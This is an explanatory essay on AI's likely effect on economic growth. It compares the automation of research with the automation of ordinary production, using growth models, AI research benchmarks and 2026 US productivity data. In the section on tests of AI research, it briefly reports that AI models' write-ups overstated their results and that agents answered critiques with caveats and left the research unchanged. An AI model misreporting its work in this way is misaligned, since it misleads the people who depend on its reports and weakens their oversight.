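Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had set out the theory behind this in their 2023 paper *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If AI systems can do people's work, an economy can expand its workforce as well as its capital. Doubling both would more than double output, because a larger economy also produces more ideas.

### Growth without automated research

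Trammell and Korinek show that automated production can drive growth even if nobody has any new ideas. In their simplest model, machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. A is what one machine produces in a year and B is what one worker produces. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year.

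When machines do not need workers to operate them, the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, so capital no longer has diminishing returns.

Suppose people save a fraction s of output to build machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. The number of machines then grows at the rate s × Y/K − d. As machines accumulate, they come to produce nearly all output, so Y/K approaches A, which gives:

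long-run growth = sA − d

With a saving rate of 20% and wear of 5% a year, growth depends on how quickly a machine produces its own cost:

| Time a machine takes to produce its own cost | A | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.33 | 1.7% a year |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 5% a year |
| 1 year | 1 | 15% a year |
| 7 months | 1.75 | 30% a year |

Growth in the top row is no faster than it is today. Machines that can do every job therefore speed up growth only if they are also cheap to build. Trammell and Korinek make the same qualification, and expect rapid growth unless machines copy themselves slowly or people save very little.

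In this model the workers' own output, BL, stays the same while total output grows. If total output grows by 15% a year, it doubles about every five years, and the workers' share of income halves with each doubling. Their wages stay the same. If machines were close but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages would rise, because each worker would have more machines to work with over time.

Better machines would make growth accelerate, even if AI systems did none of the research to improve them. If engineers raised A by 1% a year, A would double in 70 years, and growth in the third row would rise from 15% to 35% a year.

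Growth could speed up even if people remained essential in some industries. Suppose robots can build robots, but restaurants and nurseries still need human staff. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in those services is one, and capital's share is one third, 15% annual growth in capital raises consumption by 5% a year. If the elasticity is below one, as most estimates suggest, the supply of human staff would limit consumption.

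Natural resources impose another limit. If machines do all work but capital receives only 95% of income because land and minerals earn the rest, the formula g/(1 − α) implies that each percentage point of TFP growth eventually brings 20 points of output growth. TFP growth of 0.9% a year, the recent American rate, would eventually support output growth of 18% a year. But if TFP stopped growing, output would eventually stop growing too, because ever more machines would have to share the same land.

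Automating research alone would do much less for long-run growth if λ/β is one third. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider automated production the more reliable route to fast growth, although automated research could be more explosive if the ratio is high enough.

### How the number of AI workers changes the comparison

Erdil and Barnett's figures imply that automating ordinary work would contribute more to economic growth than automating research if AI increased both kinds of labour by the same percentage. But far fewer people work in research than in other jobs, so a given number of AI workers would increase research labour by a much larger percentage than ordinary labour.

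The table below applies their figures to three quantities of AI labour. It assumes that research labour starts at one twentieth of labour in general and that AI can do either kind of work as well as people can. The last column uses the higher response implied by Bloom and colleagues' parameters, 0.3% for each 1%.

| AI labour added, relative to present human labour | Output if all of it does ordinary work | Output if all of it does research (response of 0.12) | Output if all of it does research (response of 0.3) |
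|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times | 1.09 times | 1.23 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times as much | 16 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |

In the top row, the AI workers double research effort but expand the ordinary workforce by only 5%, so they are worth more in research even at the lower response. In the bottom row, they are worth more in ordinary work at either response. In between, where they are worth more depends on which response is right.

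The research columns are probably too high for the near future. They show gains that take years or decades to arrive, and they don't account for any shortage of laboratories, patients or chips. The ordinary-work column is probably too low, because it holds capital fixed, whereas a larger workforce would attract investment.

This calculation also shows why research's share of past growth cannot settle the dispute. Research effort grew by about 4% a year in the past, but AI could multiply it by 20 within a few years. Research would then add far more to growth than before, even if each 1% increase in effort helped no more than it used to.

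The cost of AI workers determines which row of the table applies. Critics of the Epoch AI article expect the first systems that can do a whole job to be expensive to run, so there would be few of them. Companies would then use them to replace the highest-paid people, including AI researchers.

### Private and social value

By the same figures, an extra dollar spent on research labour eventually adds four dollars of output. Labour earns about 60% of output, and research labour earns a twentieth of that, or about 3%. Hiring 1% more research labour therefore costs 0.03% of output and eventually adds 0.12%. The gain is closer to three dollars per dollar spent if we also count the cost of laboratory equipment. An extra dollar spent on ordinary labour adds about one dollar, since employers pay workers roughly what they add.

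Even if research is worth that much more at the margin, companies don't do more of it, partly because much of the gain goes to others. Erdil and Barnett use this fact to predict where companies will deploy AI, and the prediction seems sound. But the same fact means that revenue understates the value of research to society. They dispute a claim about the most "socially or economically valuable" use of AI, and weak incentives to do research are not evidence that research has little social value.

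A government could pay for the research that companies neglect. It might also put research first for reasons unrelated to total output. AI that designed chips, weapons or defences against hacking could add more to a country's power than AI that did everyone's accounts, even if the accounting AI added more to GDP. Critics similarly point out that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP.

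### Which jobs AI could take over first

Erdil and Barnett tested the common expectation that AI will master science early because scientists seem to spend their time reasoning. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do from O*NET, an American survey of occupations, and judged that only six need reasoning alone, among them writing papers, applying for grants and teaching. Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures was in this group. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

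They also asked the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need skilled computer use and those that need physical presence. Much of the work needed more than reasoning. They conclude that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most routine jobs, so society would go through several waves of job losses before scientific progress sped up sharply.

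The result depends on what counts as reasoning. The eight tasks that failed the test include planning studies and investigating the causes of diseases. These may require long projects and cooperation with colleagues, but a scientist can do much of that work at a computer. Only three of the eight are clearly manual: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment. An AI that could manage long projects on a computer would therefore be able to do well over six of the tasks, even if it couldn't do physical work such as stocking shelves.

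Medical scientists also do more laboratory work than many other researchers. Mathematicians do none, and AI has already proved famous theorems while people still do most routine jobs. AI research is in between, because its experiments require chips but few other physical tools.

Critics give several reasons why AI research might be automated early. An AI can try many ideas using few resources and keep the best one, so even an unreliable system is useful if it is occasionally brilliant, whereas a surgeon must be consistently reliable. Few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies also understand their own research better than they understand nursing or law, and they have records of how their staff did it. These arguments are convincing for AI research but give little reason to expect the same of drug development.

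Trammell and Korinek cite more systematic evidence from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who compared 11 groups of jobs and found that "scientists and researchers" were the most exposed to language models, followed by "technologists". Earlier waves of automation had mostly affected less skilled work.

But a job can be highly exposed without being close to full automation. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) explains that Eloundou and colleagues count a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Their broader measure also includes tasks where that speedup would require additional software built on the model. A scientist who writes every paper in half the time is highly exposed but still has to run the experiments. The finding therefore suggests that AI will help researchers early, which is compatible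 with Erdil and Barnett's view that it will replace them late.

Erdil and Barnett's historical evidence has a similar limitation. Like Jones, they point out that earlier tools automated parts of research without dramatic acceleration. Critics reply that these tools all still needed a scientist, who could concentrate for only a few hours a day. Full automation would remove that limit. Until it arrives, though, the record of partial automation is the better guide, and it suggests modest gains.

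### Research that brings automated production sooner

Automating research could matter greatly even if automating production matters more for growth. As Trammell and Korinek point out, automating research could bring forward the machines that automate production. Suppose that, at the present pace, engineers would take another 40 years to develop cheap robots that can do any job. If automated research made them five times as fast, they would take only eight, and the economy would reach the growth rates of automated production 32 years earlier. An accountant would credit the extra output in those 32 years to the robots, but most of it would not have existed in that period without the faster research.

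Automating ordinary work also helps research, since robots that build chip factories and laboratories give AI researchers more chips and lab space. Even the chip-production feedback loop, the strongest of the three that Forethought describes, depends on manufacturing as well as ideas.

The size of this effect depends on what is delaying the robots. If engineers lack good designs, more research helps a great deal. If they lack records of how people handle unusual situations at work, AI may have to do ordinary jobs first to learn them, which makes Erdil and Barnett's order of events more likely.

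### How the choice of channel shapes forecasts

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes in its literature review that most economic research on automation concerns production, though work on AI in research is growing. The best-known low forecast, in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), covers only savings on tasks that people already do.

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise American TFP by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) sets out the four numbers that Acemoglu multiplies to get this figure. AI could affect tasks that account for 19.9% of GDP, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks. It would save 27% of the labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost.

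Acemoglu says he leaves "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science" out of his estimate because he thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. The estimate is therefore not evidence that automated research would have a small effect once it arrived.

Acemoglu's method also leaves out the growth Trammell and Korinek describe. If AI could do every task profitably and reduce labour costs to zero, the first three numbers would each be 100%, and the formula would give a gain of 57% over the decade. That is the maximum, because the formula adds up savings on a fixed amount of work and leaves out any increase in the number of machine workers. It comes from a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten that is accurate only for small changes, so it suits the modest effects Acemoglu expects but cannot be used to test whether much larger ones are possible.

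Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with other studies. They assume that AI can affect 60% of tasks and that falling computing costs will make it profitable for half of them. They also put the labour savings at 40%, because they include an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu had set aside as too narrow. TFP growth then rises by 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his figure. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points, so the available studies leave the effect very uncertain. As a check, they also compare AI with earlier technologies. It would add about 1.3 points a year if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000.

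A more recent paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), extrapolates from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It replaces Acemoglu's 27% with a productivity gain of 175% and leaves out his deduction for unprofitable tasks. Multiplying 19.9%, 175.1% and 57% gives about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. But a 175% productivity gain cuts the labour cost of each task by only 64%. Using 64% instead gives a ten-year gain of about 7%, or less than 2% with Acemoglu's deduction restored.

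Bontadini and colleagues come closer to measuring the research channel. They divide the economy into an "upstream" part that produces commercial knowledge, including software, R&D, designs and marketing, and a "downstream" part that uses it. AI makes the upstream part more productive, and the rest of the economy then invests more in its cheaper products:

added growth = upstream share × productivity advantage × (1 + 1 / labour share)

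The estimate for the United States uses an upstream share of 15%, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points a year and a labour share of 60%, and comes to one extra percentage point of growth in output per hour each year. The estimate for Europe, with a smaller upstream share and advantage, is 0.3 points.

The 2.5-point advantage is the least reliable number in this calculation. TFP in the American software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole between 2012 and 2017, and 4.7 points faster between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the increase to generative AI, although ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. They also assume that design and marketing will benefit as much as software has. On the other hand, they leave out scientific breakthroughs and the benefits that spill over to other firms.

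| Estimate | What it counts | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Savings on existing tasks | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, same formula | Savings on existing tasks | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) |
| Aghion and Bunel, historical comparison | Adoption on the scale of computers or electricity | 0.8–1.3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Savings on existing tasks, with extrapolated gains | About 1.8 |
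| Bontadini and colleagues | Faster commercial innovation and the use of its results | 1.0 (US), 0.3 (Europe) |

None of these estimates includes machines that multiply in number or AI that takes over scientific research, so they have little bearing on the dispute between Erdil and Barnett and the people they criticise. Much higher forecasts usually include one or both. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that most economists who study AI ignore the possibility that it will improve itself, while most work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints of running an AI laboratory.

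In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) traces the range of forecasts to assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how far institutions slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation. He uses the first to explain the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Anton Korinek's scenarios, which reach growth of 18% a year. Shenk calls this a 25-fold difference, but Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, so the yearly figures differ about 250-fold. By Shenk's account, assumptions about ordinary tasks can produce a gap of that size without any assumption that AI will do research.

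### Three questions in one dispute

Which channel comes first depends on AI's abilities and costs. AI will probably transform research in mathematics and software before it can do most physical jobs, and do most office work before it can run a biology laboratory without people. If research comes first, economic statistics may not give much warning. Trammell and Korinek note that a rapid takeoff led by research could begin while the economy still looked normal.

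The kind of work that AI automates first need not be the kind where it adds more to output at a given date. A discovery made by AI may not raise output until a decade later, whereas a firm that automates its accounts saves money at once. Total wages are also far higher for ordinary work than for research, so automating ordinary work will probably account for most of AI's measured contribution in the early years, even if an extra AI worker would eventually add more in research.

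Aghion and Bunel treat the growth gains from automated production as temporary, ending once every firm has adopted AI, and those from automated research as permanent. Both claims are uncertain. If ideas get harder to find, a one-time increase in research effort raises growth only for a while. And if machines can build more machines, automated production can keep raising output without new ideas until land or minerals run short. After that, growth would again depend on technical progress, but the economy could pay for far more research than it can today.

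## What AI has done to research and productivity so far

AI can raise productivity through research only if it helps with research tasks, those tasks produce discoveries, and people put the discoveries to use. As of December 2026, the evidence is strongest at the start of this chain. AI does much of the engineering in AI research and has proved famous theorems, but American productivity statistics show no clear effect of either. They probably wouldn't show one yet even if AI were transforming research, because most discoveries take years to affect output.

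### Tests of AI on research tasks

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two skills. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem. The experts and AI models being tested only proposed experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them all out, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

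If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

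Computing power is a weak link in AI research, so a researcher who gets the same result from the same chip in half the time is very valuable. But every TasteVal problem had a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with could see their scores.

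The models also invented very little. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a component new to the scientific literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still did not fully solve the problem.

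Much research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for chips. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

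The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both studies, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Two studies are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

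Older models don't fully explain these failures, because the agents in the main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. So a model can come close to experts at improving a known score and still be poor at deciding what would answer an open question.

### AI research inside OpenAI

Companies' own records show the same contrast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

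Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of this improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. It also reports that the researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of the researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

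The amount of work that agents do is easier to measure than its value. OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more chips by then, so the agents may not be the only cause. When OpenAI asked researchers a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

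### Which discoveries could raise output

AI has made its most famous discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Engineers have long used approximate solutions of these equations to design aircraft. The proof does not make those approximations more accurate, but its methods could lead to better ones.

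OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Most computer scientists take this to mean that no fast method can do it in every case. The proof may save researchers from looking for such methods, but it does not improve any company's schedules or delivery routes.

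A third result could affect output more directly. Airlines and oil refineries plan using linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources as well as possible. In November OpenAI released an efficient linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. If it is faster than existing software, firms could solve larger planning problems or update their plans more often.

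In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first linear programming algorithm with a strong guarantee of efficiency, but on real problems it was slower than the method people already used. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm, however, led to methods that commercial software still uses. A theoretical advance in this field can therefore be worth a great deal to industry or almost nothing, and the only way to find out which is to test it on real problems.

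AI's work in biology could eventually raise economic output by leading to new medicines. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs, or one in nine, bound to their targets, according to UA.News. A protein that binds to the right target might block a disease, but researchers still have to put it through the same slow tests as any other drug.

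Evidence that AI discoveries lead to more products is scarcer than it once seemed. In May 2025 MIT disowned a widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers wrote as a doctoral student there. MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper's figures should not be used as evidence. The paper had seemed to follow AI's effect from the laboratory to the market. It reported that scientists at a large company had used AI to discover 44% more materials, and that patent applications rose by 39% and new products also increased.

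### Why more papers do not mean more ideas

In September 2026, researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, a server where they share work before peer review, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. But AI makes papers easier to write whether or not it helps anyone find new ideas. If a team once reported four results in a single paper and now has AI write them up separately, it produces four times as many papers without discovering anything more.

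In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's staff described a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions rose again the following month, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. Growth economists avoid the problem of counting thin papers by measuring research productivity from growth instead, although they learn little this way until the growth occurs.

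Counting only papers that reviewers accept would help less than one might expect. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the submissions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

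Surveys of what scientists use have a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Language models are therefore common in biology, but an acknowledgement alone doesn't show whether the model chose the experiments or only corrected the grammar.

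### How long discoveries take to affect output

People adopt a discovery quickly if they can soon tell that it works and don't have to change much else to use it. Hurricane forecasting meets both conditions, because forecasters can run a new model alongside the old ones and compare each forecast with the actual storm a few days later. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools.

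An extra day's warning of a storm gives ports time to secure cargo and families time to leave. But little of this benefit will appear in measured productivity. GDP does not count the lives saved, and it counts repairs after the storm as output, so preventing damage can lower GDP for a time.

Medicine is much slower. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that the bacterial system behind CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023. Researchers spent those 11 years turning the method into a treatment and testing it on patients. AI might shorten the development much more than the testing.

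Across the whole economy, the delays are closer to those in medicine than to those in weather forecasting. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that after Congress increased civilian research budgets, TFP barely changed for several years, then rose, and was still higher 15 years later. A discovery that AI made in autumn 2026 could therefore hardly have raised American output by December, however valuable it turns out to be.

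Ordinary uses of AI can also take time to raise productivity. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that with earlier widely used technologies, measured productivity gains came years after the investment. One reason is that firms have to reorganise their work. Suppose two bakers spend a month entering recipes and orders into a new planning system. Their hours count as labour, but the system they set up may not count as output, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve.

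### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Such figures are unreliable, and statisticians had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4% to 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but only about the average since 1987.

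The latest official TFP figures are for 2025. In its March 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divided the growth of output per hour as follows:

| Percentage points a year | 1987–2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital deepening | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Make-up of the workforce | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The Bureau has since raised its estimates of growth in output per hour to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). TFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, even though more people were using AI at work. A single year proves little, however, because TFP can swing much more sharply than technology changes. In FRED's record of the official series, TFP rose by 3.9% in 2021 and fell by 1.1% in 2022.

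TFP also rises when firms work their existing staff and machines harder. If the bakery has a queue all day instead of long quiet periods, its bakers sell more bread per hour without learning anything new. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP measure that tries to remove this effect. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

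CSIS has another explanation for the pickup in productivity growth. During the pandemic, many firms kept more workers than they needed, and since 2022 they have met rising demand without hiring many more. Growth in hours worked later slowed the most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one drawn from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up. But the industry figures end in 2024, before companies had today's AI agents.

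*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. This is more favourable than the CSIS finding but need not contradict it. Industries such as information services were already major sources of productivity growth in the 2010s, so their recent growth may owe little to AI. In the same paper, AI use explained less than 3% of the differences between industries in how much their contributions to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

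The broadest recent review is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the pickup in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June, so it offers little evidence about the models released since.

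Brynjolfsson disagrees. In his view, reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, the United States is leaving the flat part of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, but the official figure is now 2.3%. The J-curve makes it reasonable to expect gains later, but it is hard to test for now because low growth today would also be consistent with AI never delivering large gains.

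### Separating research, ordinary use and investment

AI can raise measured growth through discoveries, ordinary use at work and the construction of data centres. These effects differ greatly in how long they last, so a forecast of AI's effect on growth should treat them separately.

Economists can estimate the effect of ordinary AI use on productivity from how much people use it and how much time it saves. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but they used it in just under 6% of all working hours. Realtid's *AI lyfter inte produktiviteten* reports an analysis by *The Economist* that puts the contribution to productivity growth at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. That range is plausible. If AI made 6% of hours 25% more productive, the workforce would get 1.5% more done, or half a point a year over three years.

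But such a calculation assumes that saved time becomes extra output. A programmer who writes code faster may wait longer for a colleague to check it. Soto and colleagues suggest bottlenecks like this as one reason experiments consistently find gains on single tasks while national figures show so little. In their comparison, productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI has followed fairly steady trends. A quarter-point effect would also be hard to see among the other changes in the economy. For example, Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, which raises average productivity because output per worker is relatively low there.

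Estimates of the effect of data centres are even further apart. Economists' estimates of the share of American growth in 2025 that came from investment in AI range from none to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Much of the disagreement is about imports. Computing equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of a data centre, and American companies buy much of it from Asia. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and imports all the equipment, about $750 million of that spending adds nothing to American GDP.

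These are also estimates of GDP growth, not productivity growth. Building a data centre adds to hours worked as well as output, so it need not raise output per hour. Once the chips are running, they count as capital, but capital deepening contributed no more in 2025 than its long-run average. All information processing equipment, which includes computers, added only 0.3 percentage points to the growth of capital in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With a capital share of one third, that is about 0.1 points of output growth. The 2025 figures are preliminary and less detailed, so they may not yet show the effect of the latest data centres.

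The closest thing to a measurement of AI's effect on research covers all software. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software and the R&D behind it produced half of the growth in American output per hour between 2017 and 2024, or about one percentage point a year. They also attribute half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–17 to software, according to the fuller abstract that MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, published for a talk on the paper. This is a large effect for a single kind of innovation, but most of the period came before ChatGPT, and the estimate includes payroll systems and computer games as well as AI. It also combines the effects of making software and using it. None of these studies isolates what AI has added to growth by making discoveries.

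### Whether AI is automating research or ordinary jobs first

Erdil and Barnett predicted that several waves of job losses would come before AI sharply accelerated science. No such wave has appeared in national figures so far. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms have hired fewer young workers without dismissing many people. Labour's share of output did fall to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest since records began in 1947. Replacing workers with machines would lower that share, but so would a rise in profits for any other reason.

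AI researchers use AI far more than other workers. OpenAI's agents work several workdays for each workday of its human staff, whereas the average American worker used AI for a few minutes per working hour in late 2025. This fits the view of Erdil and Barnett's critics that AI companies would automate their own research early. However, the gap is partly due to differences in adoption. OpenAI's staff understand the tools unusually well and work for the company that makes them, while an accountant might be able to hand over just as much work but not have tried.

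Tests of ability show a smaller difference. In November 2026 Epoch AI published the results of testing six recent models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Much of this work is research and analysis, so the result is weak evidence about warehouses or shops. It shows that doing well on tests is not enough to replace an office worker, just as doing well on TasteVal was not enough to produce a publishable study.

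The evidence suggests that AI's progress has depended more on the type of task than on whether the work is research or an ordinary job. AI has advanced fastest at tasks done on a computer where someone can quickly check the result, such as proving theorems and much programming, whether in a laboratory or a bank. It has advanced more slowly at choosing questions and knowing when to abandon an approach. Within AI research, agents were far better at monitoring a training run than at harder engineering, and people still supplied most of the central ideas.

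Mathematics is the clearest exception to the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, but their prediction was about science as a whole and about AI that can do a researcher's entire job. No test has yet shown AI doing that outside mathematics. Better evidence would compare the same stage of automation in different occupations. Epoch AI has made a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. Similar yearly ratings for biologists, accountants and electricians would show which jobs are closest to full automation before the effects appear in employment figures.
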